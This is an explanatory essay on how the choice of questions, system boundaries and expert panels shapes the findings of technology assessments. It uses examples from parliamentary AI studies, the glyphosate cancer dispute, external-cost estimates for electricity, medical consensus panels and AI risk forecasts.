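# Can the findings of a technology assessment be separated from the choice of its questions and design? Impartial advice on AI

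## What a technology assessment is and what "separated" can mean

A technology assessment is a study of a technology's likely effects, meant to inform public decisions. Parliaments have commissioned such studies since the 1970s, on subjects including generic drugs, missile defence, care robots and, lately, artificial intelligence. The offices that do the work usually promise impartial advice, in which researchers set out the facts and elected politicians then judge them. Critics doubt that anyone can divide the work so cleanly, because somebody has to decide beforehand which facts to look for. For example, a committee that asks how much electricity AI data centres use may learn nothing about jobs.

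The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress and also carries out technology assessments, describes them in its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) as a "thorough and balanced analysis" of how an innovation interacts with society, the environment and the economy, now and in the foreseeable future. An older definition by Joseph Coates, reproduced in TU Delft's *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment*, emphasized consequences that are "unintended, indirect or delayed". The Delft text also records an early disagreement between writers who saw assessment as a neutral search for facts and others who wanted the assessor to take a stand on whether a technology serves the public good.

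### Why the US Congress wanted its own assessors

Technology assessment began in the US Congress in the 1960s, when federal spending on research was growing fast and the scientists who advised the government mostly advised the president. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, complained in 1963 that members had to take "a great deal on faith". That year Senator Edward Bartlett, in a speech that appears in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, pointed out that committees often heard expert testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, a history of the Office's founding, judges the wish for advice independent of the executive branch to be the more important of two factors, the other being worry about the environment. Representative Emilio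 Daddario, who led the subcommittee on the matter, first raised the idea of technology assessment in 1966 and introduced a bill in 1970. He spoke openly of "evaluation" and wanted Congress to weigh both desirable and undesirable consequences.

Opponents in industry called the idea "technology arrestment", and the economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that no committee could work out the effects of technology even for the past. Daddario responded by stressing the information Congress would get and denying any plan to regulate. When the bill reached the House floor in 1972, members also feared that the new office would make policy in their place. Marvin Esch, a Republican supporter, assured them that its functions were informational and did not extend to control "or even recommendation". The House passed the bill 256 to 118.

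The distinction between information and judgement entered American technology assessment because it was needed to win votes, before anyone needed it as a theory of knowledge. It may still be a good distinction, but the law draws it less clearly than the speeches did. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* called for "competent, unbiased information" on the physical, biological, economic, social and political effects of technology. It also gave the new Office of Technology Assessment the basic function of providing early indications of "probable beneficial and adverse impacts", and calling an impact beneficial is already a judgement. The office produced some 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress stopped its funding in 1995.

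European parliaments faced the same imbalance. Grunwald (2026), writing as head of the German office, recounts their history in *Science Advice to Parliaments*. The German parliament, the Bundestag, debated creating its own office as early as 1973, without result. Denmark, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and France set theirs up in the 1980s. France did so because members of its parliament had concluded that they could not evaluate the government's decisions on nuclear, space and cable programmes. The European Parliament launched a pilot in March 1987 and made it permanent in September 1988, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA). Several of these offices founded EPTA in 1990, and its *Full Members* page now lists fourteen full members and ten associates. The German office, known as TAB,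 also opened in 1990 and has since written more than 200 reports. Its current programme, which runs to the end of 2027, includes a study of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

### One study from request to options

GAO began doing technology assessments in 2002. In April 2025 it published one on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. GAO did not pick the topic. Senators Edward Markey and Gary Peters had asked for an assessment of the technology's potential harms, including environmental ones, and of ways to mitigate them, according to Senator Markey's office in *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025). No scientific result required anyone to put this topic ahead of others. The National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the US government, warned early on that without criteria, priorities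 would be set "by accident or by the political muscle of interested groups".

After the topic is chosen, the team scopes the study by fixing the exact question, limits, methods and timetable. GAO's handbook lists ways to set the limits, including by maturity of the technology, period, economic sector, region, type of effect and available information. For the generative AI study, the senators had asked about harms, but after scoping the study also covered benefits. *Artificial Intelligence/Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects*, by the law firm Mitchell Williams, lists the study's three questions: what the environmental effects might be, what the human effects might be, and which policies could enhance the benefits or mitigate the effects.

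The team then chooses which disciplines and experts to involve. GAO can draw on its own economists, statisticians, engineers and lawyers, and it sometimes pays the National Academies to help find outside experts. The outside experts who advise on the design may later review the draft. This is efficient, but a gap they missed in the design can also go unnoticed in the review.

Next the researchers gather evidence and judge its quality. GAO's teams have used interviews, literature reviews, expert meetings, surveys and site visits, all of which are subject to the agency's general standards of evidence. The evidence they can collect depends on what others have measured or agreed to disclose. GAO's generative AI study, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that companies generally do not report the details of their energy and water use, and that most existing estimates of environmental effects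 focus on energy.

The findings followed from that. Generative AI uses significant energy and water, and its benefits and risks as a whole are "unknown or unclear". The last step is a set of policy options, which GAO presents with their trade-offs but does not rank or recommend. An earlier choice still limits which options are included, because the team first sets a policy objective for them to serve. In GAO's assessment of 5G mobile networks, the objective was to achieve the expected capabilities and uses of 5G in the United States, so an option to build less of it would hardly have fitted. To guard against this problem, GAO tells teams to choose an objective that does not favour a single course of action.

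In practice the steps overlap. GAO describes the process as iterative, and expects teams to go back and revise the scope when they learn something new. The question therefore affects what evidence a team gathers, and that evidence can in turn change the question.

### Facts first, judgement after

Many assessment bodies sort these steps into two phases. In the descriptive phase, researchers establish what is or may become the case. In the evaluative phase, somebody, usually a politician, decides how good, bad or acceptable that is and what to do about it. The Europäische Akademie (2021), reporting on a European project about the field's methods, put "a sound scientific understanding" of the phenomena at the core of any assessment, followed by communication to decision-makers and the public. Grunwald describes a similar arrangement at TAB, where scientists have the mandate to provide knowledge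 and politicians the mandate to evaluate it, and borrows a metaphor in which researchers are the mapmakers and policymakers the navigators.

Mohr (1999), in *Technology Assessment in Theory and Practice*, shows how a study can assign the two phases to different experts. Mohr's academy in Stuttgart brought together 38 experts to study gene technology. Those from scientific institutions had to say what was possible, those from industry and economics how much of it was likely to become industrially relevant, and sociologists and philosophers which parts of the industrially relevant technology were desirable, and why. Everyone kept to the questions they were competent to answer. But each question covered only what remained after the previous one, which has a consequence that Mohr does not discuss. A treatment for a rare disease might be possible but of no interest to industry. It would be excluded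 at the second question, and the sociologists and philosophers would never consider whether it was desirable.

The simplest objection to separating findings from design is that whoever designs an assessment has already decided what it will cover. GAO acknowledges in its handbook that scoping decisions "may ultimately affect the conclusions" an assessment can draw, so teams should record what they left out. Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019) go further in *Making the invisible visible*. They argue that any assessment requires some form of evaluation, and that an office that insists on its neutrality hides the values in its own design. Michalos (1983), in *Technology Assessment, Facts and Values*, had already called appeals to a distinction between facts and values in this field "at least useless and at most dangerous".

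*Goodbye Expert-Based Policy Advice?* (2021), by researchers at TAB, reviews 30 of the office's own studies of digital technology and finds references to norms or values in all of them. Social goals such as access and good working conditions came up in 18, economic goals in 17 and environmental goals in eight. Often the value came with the topic parliament had chosen. For example, the Bundestag ordered a study of the energy consumption of digital infrastructure, which makes little sense unless saving energy matters. The count shows that values are present in the reports, but not that any particular finding would have been different without them. Grunwald, who defends the separate mandates, writes in the same article of the "impossibility of strictly separating facts and values". The two camps are closer on this point than their public positions suggest, but they disagree about what follows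 from it.

### Three questions under one word

The question is difficult partly because people use "separated" in three senses. Sometimes they mean a division of labour, in which different people choose the topic and do the study. One can check this in the organisation's rules and contracts. Sometimes they mean that the evidence supports a finding regardless of why anyone asked the question, which one can check by looking at the data and the reasoning. And sometimes they mean that another reasonable design, used by equally honest and competent researchers, would have left the reader with the same overall view of the technology. A reader can rarely tell this from a single report, because it depends on what a differently designed study would have found.

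An invented case shows how the answer can depend on the sense of "separated". A parliamentary committee asks its assessment office whether AI software wrongly refuses fewer welfare claims than human clerks do. The researchers check 10,000 comparable decisions by each and find 200 wrongful refusals by the software and 300 by the clerks. The roles are separate, since the committee asked the question and the researchers did the counting. The evidence for the finding also doesn't depend on why the committee asked. If its chair turned out to have hoped to help the software's maker, the counts would still be 200 and 300.

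Suppose a second, equally careful team also records how long each mistake lasts. It finds that the clerks correct their errors in two weeks on average, while the software's errors take sixteen because nobody at the counter can explain them. Claimants then lose 600 weeks of payments under the clerks (300 × 2) and 3,200 under the software (200 × 16). Every sentence in both reports is true, but readers of the first will think claimants are better off with the software, while readers of the second will think they are better off with the clerks.

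Other changes to the case would change the other answers. If the researchers had proposed the topic themselves, there would have been no division of labour, but the count would have been just as good. If they had let the software's maker pick the 10,000 files, the committee and the office would still have had separate roles, but the finding would have lost its support. Grunwald's point about separate mandates therefore concerns the division of labour, while Lucivero and colleagues' complaint about hidden choices in the design mostly concerns the overall picture, so both can be right about the same report.

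### Impartiality, neutrality and independence

Technology assessment offices describe their own virtues in equally loose terms. *Scientific independence as a constitutive part of parliamentary technology assessment* (Grunwald, 2006) lists autonomy, value-neutrality, objectivity and impartiality among the terms that people treat as near synonyms of scientific independence, but the terms are worth distinguishing. Impartiality means accepting or rejecting a claim on the evidence alone, whoever gains from it. Neutrality means serving no party's values or interests more than another's. Independence means that the people doing the study are free from instruction or pressure by interested parties. Usage in the field differs. Lucivero and colleagues, summarising Grunwald, define impartiality as giving no preference to certain value standpoints, which is neutrality as defined here.

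An assessment can have any one of these qualities without the others. In the welfare case the count of wrongful refusals was impartial, but a minister who wants to buy the software gains more from that question than the claimants do, so the study was not neutral. Civil servants acting on that minister's orders could have done the same count correctly, which would make it impartial but not independent. A professor who answers to nobody but dismisses the 200 out of dislike for the software is independent but not impartial. A report that gives equal space to the maker's figures and the claimants' figures without checking either favours no side, which may be why the format is popular, but nobody has tested the claims against the evidence.

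The American statute contains elements of both. Congress wanted information that was "unbiased" and "independently developed", and it gave the two parties equal numbers of seats on the office's board. But this meant independence from the president, and Kunkle describes how tightly members of Congress controlled the office.

TAB's contract requires scientific independence and ideological neutrality, and the institute that runs it may not instruct its head, but parliament decides what it studies. *Goodbye Expert-Based Policy Advice?* describes this as "scientific independence while maintaining political control". A steering committee with members from every parliamentary group oversees the office and works by consensus, and the reports mostly base their judgements on law and on goals that hardly anyone in German politics disputes. This makes TAB neutral among the parties in the Bundestag, but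 a view that none of those parties holds has no committee member to request a study of it.

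## How the question and the boundaries decide what can be found

Politicians choose most of the topics that GAO and TAB study, but someone has to turn each topic into a question before researchers can answer it. For example, "AI in hospitals" could become "Does this AI tool find more cancers on scans than a radiologist does?" To write that question, someone has to decide what to take for granted, what to compare the tool with and what an answer should look like. Each of those decisions rules out some findings before researchers collect any evidence.

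### What a question takes for granted

A question presupposes whatever must be true for any of its answers to be true. Suppose a health committee asks its assessment office which safeguards would make the cancer tool acceptable. Whether the office names one safeguard or ten, its answer assumes that some set of safeguards would be enough. Researchers who conclude that none would be enough have to reject the question, which is awkward when the client expects a list. The question about finding cancers assumes less, but it still assumes that finding more cancers means better care. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, and a tool that mostly finds those does less good than the number of cancers it finds suggests.

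The choice of comparison can decide whether a technology looks good. In an invented example, a hospital reads 100,000 scans a year. One radiologist reading each scan finds 500 cancers, a radiologist working with an AI tool finds 540, and two radiologists who both read every scan find 550. With the tool, a radiologist finds 40 more cancers than one working alone and 10 fewer than the pair. Both comparisons can be fair. If the hospital can't afford a second reader, the gain of 40 is what matters to its patients. If the tool costs as much as a second reader, the loss of 10 matters more. If an assessment asks only how many cancers the tool misses, readers will supply their own comparison, which may well be with a radiologist who never misses any.

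A question also fixes what counts as an answer. However careful its tests, a team asked which of three tools is most accurate will name one, even if all three do worse than the hospital's radiologists. If the senators had asked GAO for a single figure covering all the effects of generative AI, the agency could hardly have replied, as it did in 2025, that the overall benefits and risks were "unknown or unclear". A client willing to hear "none of these" or "nobody knows" has to allow for those answers in the request.

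### One forecast in two wordings

The effect of a question's wording is usually hard to measure, because different wordings tend to come from different people using different evidence. A 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving different wordings to different respondents, drawn from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116.

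The two questions are nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

Grace and colleagues assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups should have been about equally knowledgeable about AI. Differences in knowledge or temperament therefore can't explain a gap this large, and nearly all of it must come from the way the question was put. Part of the effect may come from what preceded the question. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. There was also real disagreement, since respondents who read the same wording still gave widely different dates.

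AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so neither date is useful as a current forecast. But a parliament that had commissioned only the second wording at the time would have received a forecast of full automation in the next century. Nothing in the answers would have shown that the other wording brought the date forward by almost seventy years.

### Which effects, people, places and years count

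After choosing its question, a team has to decide which effects, people, places and years to count and which to leave out. The line between them is called the system boundary.

In the invented hospital, the AI tool catches 40 more cancers a year than a radiologist alone. With the tool, the hospital also calls back more healthy patients for further checks. These checks take up staff and scanner time, so 25 other patients there get their diagnoses late. The hospital then stops paying its part of the salaries of radiologists it shared with a neighbouring district. They leave, and the district misses 30 cancers it would otherwise have caught.

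| What the study counts | Sum | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found on the scans the tool reads | 40 | +40 |
| All diagnoses in the hospital | 40 − 25 | +15 |
| All diagnoses in both districts | 40 − 25 − 30 | −15 |

As with the two reports on welfare claims, all three results would be true, and a reader's view of the tool would depend on which one they saw.

Adding up the cases also involves a choice, because it gives each case equal weight. A late diagnosis then counts as much as a missed cancer, though many doctors would say that it counts for less. If a late diagnosis has the weight *w* compared with a missed cancer, the result for both districts is 40 − 25*w* − 30, or 10 − 25*w*, which is positive when *w* is below 0.4 and negative when it is above. Measuring the average harm from delays would help, but the team would still have to decide how to compare one patient's lost months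 with another's lost life. The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. If the 40 live in a city and the 30 in a poorer rural district, the sum lets the city's gain make up for the rural district's loss.

The time boundary matters too. Suppose the neighbouring district needs a year to hire new radiologists. With equal weights, the combined result for the two districts is −15 in the first year and +15 in every later year. A one-year study finds a loss, a two-year study finds no net effect, and a five-year study finds 45 extra cancers caught in time.

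Evidence usually gets weaker as the boundary widens, so the widest boundary is not always the best. It is easy to count the cancers on the hospital's own scans, but much harder to show that the neighbouring district missed 30 because of the tool and not because of a flu epidemic or an old scanner. The right boundary also depends on who has to decide. A hospital director has no say over the neighbouring district, but a ministry that pays for both needs to know about the loss there. Assessments sometimes change their boundaries for reasons of this kind, as the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, did between editions.

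### Hazard or risk in the glyphosate dispute

The long dispute over glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weed killer Roundup, shows the same mechanism in real assessments. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In September 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that the evidence best supported "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". European regulators also saw no significant cancer risk to the general public.

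The agencies had asked different questions. IARC assesses hazards and the regulators assess risks. Bayer, which now makes Roundup, quotes IARC's definitions: a hazard is something that can cause cancer under some circumstances, while a risk is an estimate of the effects to expect from actual exposure. Kabat (2019) objects in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?* that IARC therefore considers any evidence that a substance might cause cancer, however irrelevant to the amounts people encounter. IARC works this way because new uses or unforeseen exposures could make a small risk much larger.

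As worded, the two verdicts don't contradict each other. A substance may be able to cause cancer in some circumstances and still be unlikely to do so in the amounts people get from food. EPA limited its conclusion to "doses relevant for human health risk assessment", and *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) explains that these were the doses left in food and drink after farmers had used the product legally. Both verdicts could be true of a substance that is dangerous to people who spray it but not to people who eat the crop.

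Because the two agencies asked different questions, they relied on different evidence. Benbrook, who has also testified for people suing Roundup's manufacturer, compared the laboratory tests of whether glyphosate damages DNA, since the agencies differed most on that point. IARC's main tables covered 118 tests. EPA cited 51 of them, but 24 of those had used finished weed killers, in which manufacturers mix glyphosate with other ingredients, and EPA gave these little weight because it was assessing pure glyphosate. That left 27 tests, or 23% of IARC's total. EPA also considered 109 tests by manufacturers that IARC had not, and only seven of them found damage. Of the 67 published tests that IARC used and EPA either did not review or gave no weight, 55 found damage.

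The choice between the pure chemical and the finished product could matter a great deal. Nobody sprays pure glyphosate, and the added ingredients help it get through the surface of a leaf and also into human cells. In one experiment that Benbrook lists, pure glyphosate damaged the DNA of human blood cells at a concentration of 250 micromoles per litre, and a Roundup product did so at 5 micromoles. By focusing on diet, EPA also left out the people with the highest exposures, such as workers who carry a leaking sprayer on their backs for hours. IARC, by contrast, gave considerable weight to studies of people who had lived or worked near spraying, and four of the five groups in those studies showed signs of genetic damage.

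IARC had also set a boundary by leaving out unpublished studies, and EPA complained about this in 2019. The complaint is partly fair, because scientists tend not to publish tests that find no effect, so a review of published work alone may make a chemical look worse than it is. But a reviewer who relies on manufacturers' studies has to trust the manufacturers. Gorge News Center's *MAHA Pushes Glyphosate Ban as EPA Nears New Safety Review* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a journal retracted a 25-year-old study that had found glyphosate safe, after researchers discovered that Monsanto, which then made Roundup, had secretly written it.

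Benbrook's counts allow a rough check of how much of the dispute would disappear if both agencies had used the same boundaries. Over half of the manufacturers' tests, 51 of 95, used bacteria, and tests of that type almost never find damage from glyphosate. But even without the bacterial tests, manufacturers found damage in 1 of 44 tests and published researchers in 88 of 115. The gap also remains among tests that looked for broken chromosomes in living mammals exposed to finished weed killers, where manufacturers found damage in none of 15 and published researchers in 7 of 13.

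Scope therefore can't account for everything. Some of the remaining gap may come from how each side reads its results. Benbrook reports that researchers in manufacturers' studies sometimes see damage and still record the test as negative, for example because the dose was too high to be relevant to people. That is a sensible reason if the question is about risk, but damage at a very high dose is relevant evidence if the question is about hazard. The original question thus affects even whether a result counts as positive or negative, so one cannot subtract the effect of scope and call the rest a disagreement about facts.

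Researchers also disagree about whether people exposed to glyphosate are more likely to get non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Changing the question would not settle this dispute, because both sides asked the same one. A very large study of agricultural workers found no connection. Another group reanalysed its data together with data from other studies and found "a compelling link", as Balter recounts in *Does the most widely used herbicide on the planet cause human cancer?*

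In November 2026, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health published three analyses of existing studies on people and animals. According to GeekWeek's Polish report, *Niepokojące ustalenia w sprawie glifosatu*, the researchers associated glyphosate exposure with cancers of the blood and lymphatic system but warned that the human studies were not fully consistent. The blogger Health Nerd (2026) read the same documents and judged, in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, that they contained no new data and little sign of a link.

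EPA is now changing the scope of its own assessment. A court overturned the human health part of the earlier one in 2022 and ordered the agency to look again, as GeekWeek notes. The new assessment, due around the end of 2026, will cover finished weed killers and exposure at work as well as diet, according to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026). EPA also published its list of relevant studies beforehand and asked the public what was missing, as National Law Review's *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment* (2026) describes. The result will partly test how much the old scope mattered. If EPA includes the people who spray and the finished products and still finds no cancer risk, scope will look less important than Benbrook suggests. If its verdict changes, studies published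 since 2017 will be part of the reason, so the change can't be attributed to scope alone.

### The external costs of electricity

Energy economists have had the same trouble with boundaries, and they have left a longer record of numerical estimates. An external cost falls on people outside a transaction who are not compensated for it, such as someone with asthma who lives downwind of a coal plant. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers in many countries tried to estimate the external cost of each kilowatt-hour so that governments could compare coal, nuclear power, wind and other sources on equal terms. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed this work in *Studies of the Environmental Costs of Electricity* (1994).

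Sundqvist and Soderholm (2002), in *Valuing the Environmental Impacts of Electricity Generation*, gathered the published estimates and converted them into US cents at 1998 prices.

| Source of electricity | Estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 36 | 0.004 | 6.38 | 67.72 |
| Oil | 20 | 0.03 | 9.11 | 39.93 |
| Gas | 31 | 0.003 | 2.62 | 13.22 |
| Nuclear | 21 | 0.0003 | 0.81 | 64.45 |
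| Hydropower | 16 | 0 | 0.32 | 26.26 |
| Wind | 18 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Solar | 11 | 0 | 0.76 | 2.20 |
| Biomass | 22 | 0 | 2.68 | 22.09 |

At the time, the cheapest new power plants produced electricity for between 2.5 and 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The external cost of coal could thus be negligible or ten times the cost of generating the electricity, depending on the study. Sundqvist and Soderholm cite Andy Stirling, who surveyed the same literature in the 1990s, among the critics who think such studies have only limited use in making policy.

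Some of this spread makes sense, because a coal plant without filters beside a large city does more harm than a modern one on a windy coast. The thesis *Electricity externality studies* attributes only part of the variation to the plants' locations.

The boundaries explain much of the rest. Several studies of coal looked only at the power station, while others also counted mining, transport and waste. Sundqvist later found in a statistical analysis that studies of the whole chain gave higher costs, other things being equal, and that it mattered significantly whether a study counted carbon dioxide. Studies of hydropower looked for different effects. One counted only health and global warming. Another, in Norway, included fish, forests, recreation and reindeer herding and arrived at between 2.68 and 26.26 cents, whereas a European Commission study of hydropower in Norway gave 0.32. The two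 Norwegian studies also used different methods of valuation, so the choice of effects doesn't explain the whole difference.

The European Commission's research programme ExternE produced a much higher estimate after it widened the boundary of its assessment. In 1995 it put the external cost of British coal power at 0.98 cents per kilowatt-hour. In 1999 it gave a range of 4.06 to 33.01 cents, this time counting climate change and deaths from long-term exposure to air pollution, which the earlier study had left out. The programme had also switched to a way of pricing deaths that gave lower figures, so the wider boundary must have raised the estimate by more than the new pricing method reduced it.

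A boundary can also reverse a ranking. In 1988 the German economist Olav Hohmeyer estimated the external cost of fossil fuels at 2.37 to 6.53 cents per kilowatt-hour and that of nuclear power at 7.17 to 14.89. A few years later Rainer Friedrich and colleagues, also writing about Germany, put coal at 0.36 to 0.86 and nuclear at 0.03 to 0.56. Nuclear power is worse than fossil fuels on Hohmeyer's figures, but a reader of Friedrich's would probably prefer it to coal. According to Sundqvist and Soderholm, over 80% of Hohmeyer's lower estimate for nuclear power consisted of a charge for using up uranium and the cost of publicly funded research. They doubt that using up a fuel is an external cost. Without those two items the estimate would fall from 7.17 to less than 1.5 cents, below his lowest figure for fossil fuels, though that figure might also fall if he had left out a similar charge for coal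 and oil. Hohmeyer wanted to know what society would gain by replacing its existing power plants, which is a broader question than what a kilowatt-hour costs other people.

The weight an assessment gives to the future also affects its findings. Economists usually count a future harm for less the further away it is, and the discount rate sets how much less. At 3% a year, 100 dollars of damage fifty years from now counts as about 23 dollars today; at 1% it counts as about 61. With the same assumptions about the climate, the central estimate of climate damage in the 1999 ExternE studies was 1.73 cents per kilowatt-hour at 3% and 4.32 at 1%. Economists also weight people unequally when they price climate deaths at national values, because a death in a poor country then counts for less than one in a rich country.

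Some researchers tried to avoid such arguments by leaving out effects they could not value reliably, but an omitted effect counts as zero in the total. Some studies set aside about a hundred effects as negligible, and Sundqvist and Soderholm point out that many small effects can add up to a large one. Climate change was a harder case because hardly anyone thought its cost was small, yet estimates of it differed by several orders of magnitude. ExternE finally decided to publish a minimum, a central and a maximum figure. This is probably the most honest solution, although it makes the total harder for a minister to use when setting a tax.

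Averaging studies doesn't remove the effect of their boundaries either. In *The hidden costs of energy and mobility*, Sovacool, Kim and Yang (2021) combined 704 estimates from 139 studies of electricity, energy efficiency and transport. They found a mean external cost of 7.15 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, or 11.6 trillion dollars a year worldwide. They acknowledge that the studies did not share consistent "boundaries of inclusion and exclusion". In the invented hospital, the mean of +40, +15 and −15 is about 13 extra cancers caught, which is not a finding about the hospital, the district or anywhere else.

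Comparing technologies within one study is safer, because the researchers have usually drawn the same boundaries around each of them. Sundqvist and Soderholm list ten sets of estimates that cover both coal and wind in one country. In nine of them the highest figure for wind is lower than the lowest figure for coal, and in the tenth the ranges overlap. The researchers disagreed about climate change, mining and the price of a life, but wind still ranked below coal in nearly all the sets. The ranking of coal and nuclear power is less secure. Of the twelve sets that cover both, nuclear power is clearly lower in seven, and the ranges overlap in the other five. A government could have relied on the comparison with wind whichever study it used, but it would have needed to know what the researchers had counted before relying on the comparison with nuclear power.

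## How the choice of disciplines and experts changes the findings

Two teams can study the same question within the same boundaries and reach different findings because their members have different training. Suppose a health ministry sets up a panel to assess whether the AI tool that helps radiologists find cancer improves care in both districts. A radiologist will want to know how many cancers it finds. An epidemiologist, who studies disease in whole populations, will ask whether fewer people die. An economist will look for the cost of each year of life gained. A sociologist may want to watch the radiologists at work to see whether they still examine a scan carefully after the software has marked it as clear. A panel of radiologists probably wouldn't propose that last study, so its report wouldn't cover how the tool affects their attention.

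Each discipline also has its own literature and its own idea of a good explanation. An epidemiologist may accept the result of a large trial in which fewer patients died, even if nobody can explain why. An engineer may distrust the same result until somebody works out which features of a scan the software responds to, because the software might fail on images from another machine. The two can agree on every number in the trial and still disagree about how much to rely on the result.

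The rule a panel uses to combine its members' views into one text can magnify a small difference in membership. Suppose nine members rate the statement "the tool improves care" from 1 to 9, and the panel endorses it if the median, the middle rating, is at least 7. Every radiologist gives it 8 and everyone else gives it 5. With five radiologists and four others, the median is 8 and the panel endorses the statement. If an economist replaces one radiologist, the median drops to 5, although the average falls only from 6.7 to 6.3. A panel that prints only what all its members accept would omit the statement in both cases, and readers would not learn that the radiologists thought the tool worked well.

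### Doctors rating the same treatments

The best measurements of this effect come from medicine, because researchers there have often asked panels to rate the same treatments in a fixed way. In a method developed at RAND, an American research institute, staff review the literature and list the kinds of patient for whom a doctor might consider a treatment. Nine experts rate the treatment for each kind of patient from 1 to 9, first alone and then after a discussion. According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, RAND normally picks five academics and four practising clinicians so that no specialty dominates. The method measures how far the experts agree but doesn't require them to.

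In 1990 and 1991 RAND ran two such panels on spinal manipulation for low back pain. One had both medical doctors and chiropractors, who treat backs by hand, and the other had only chiropractors. *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compared the results. Both panels rated manipulation inappropriate more often than appropriate, but the all-chiropractor panel rated it appropriate more often than the mixed panel did. Each panel had only nine members, so some of the difference may have come from the particular people chosen.

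Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, looked for the same effect inside a single panel. The panel rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery that can burst. Three of its nine members were vascular surgeons, who perform the operation. All nine took part in the same discussion before giving their final ratings. Over 782 indications, the surgeons' final ratings of appropriateness averaged 5.1 and those of the other six doctors averaged 4.5. For the 221 indications where the panel considered whether the operation was necessary, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8.

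Based on these averages, the whole panel's average for appropriateness is about 4.7, and a panel of six surgeons and three others would have averaged about 4.9. This small difference could still change whether an operation near the cutoff is judged appropriate. The surgeons also agreed more closely with the guidelines of their own professional societies. According to Herrin and colleagues, this explains why the societies recommended the operation in cases where the RAND panel did not.

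Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, recruited 346 English clinicians into 20 groups, half made up only of general practitioners and half also including mental health professionals. The groups rated four treatments for chronic fatigue, irritable bowel syndrome and back pain across 64 scenarios. Profession made the largest difference to the ratings. For chronic fatigue, general practitioners rated cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy, about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, and antidepressants about 0.3 points higher.

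Discussion brought the members only a little closer together. For every point by which a member's first rating differed from the group's median, the second rating moved about 0.3 points back towards it. Mental health professionals also moved slightly further in favour of the talking therapy than general practitioners did. On these estimates, a gap of 1.2 points between the professions would have shrunk only to about 1.

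*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covered 22 comparisons of individual members and 30 of whole groups. It found that clinicians who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than those who don't. Specialty was the only characteristic whose influence had much general evidence behind it, and differences between countries followed no clear pattern. The effect has limits, since doctors surveyed about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, agreed with an expert panel on most indications, according to *Rating the appropriateness of coronary angiography*.

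We can't tell from these studies who was right, because nobody can later look up how appropriate an operation really was. A surgeon may rate an operation highly because it pays well, or because of patients who would have died without it, and either reason would produce the same rating of 5.1.

### Specialists and forecasters on AI

Forecasts are different, because events eventually show which were right. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters. Of these, 89 were experts on these risks and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They went through four stages of discussion, with incentives for accuracy and for giving explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

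Superforecasters and AI experts stayed far apart on AI. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, in which at least a tenth of humanity would die, at 2.13%, and AI experts put it at 12%. Their estimates for human extinction caused by AI were 0.38% and 3%. A parliament that had consulted only the AI experts would have heard an estimate of the risk of catastrophe more than five times as high as one that had consulted only the superforecasters.

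In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 AI sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved much towards the other. Participants looked for near-term events that would change their minds, but they expected one of the best candidates to close only about one point of a gap of roughly 20. They agreed more about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%.

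People who fear a technology are more likely to study its dangers for a living, so a panel of specialists in a risk may start with a high estimate of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this selection bias among the limits of expert surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from the early 2010s in which the bias was already visible. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The median answer was 90% among people at conferences on general AI and 50% among the most cited AI researchers, though a committee could reasonably have called either group "the AI experts".

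By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives these results, among others:

| Forecast made in 2022 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the score AI reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| Chance of the score AI reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
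| Chance of the score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
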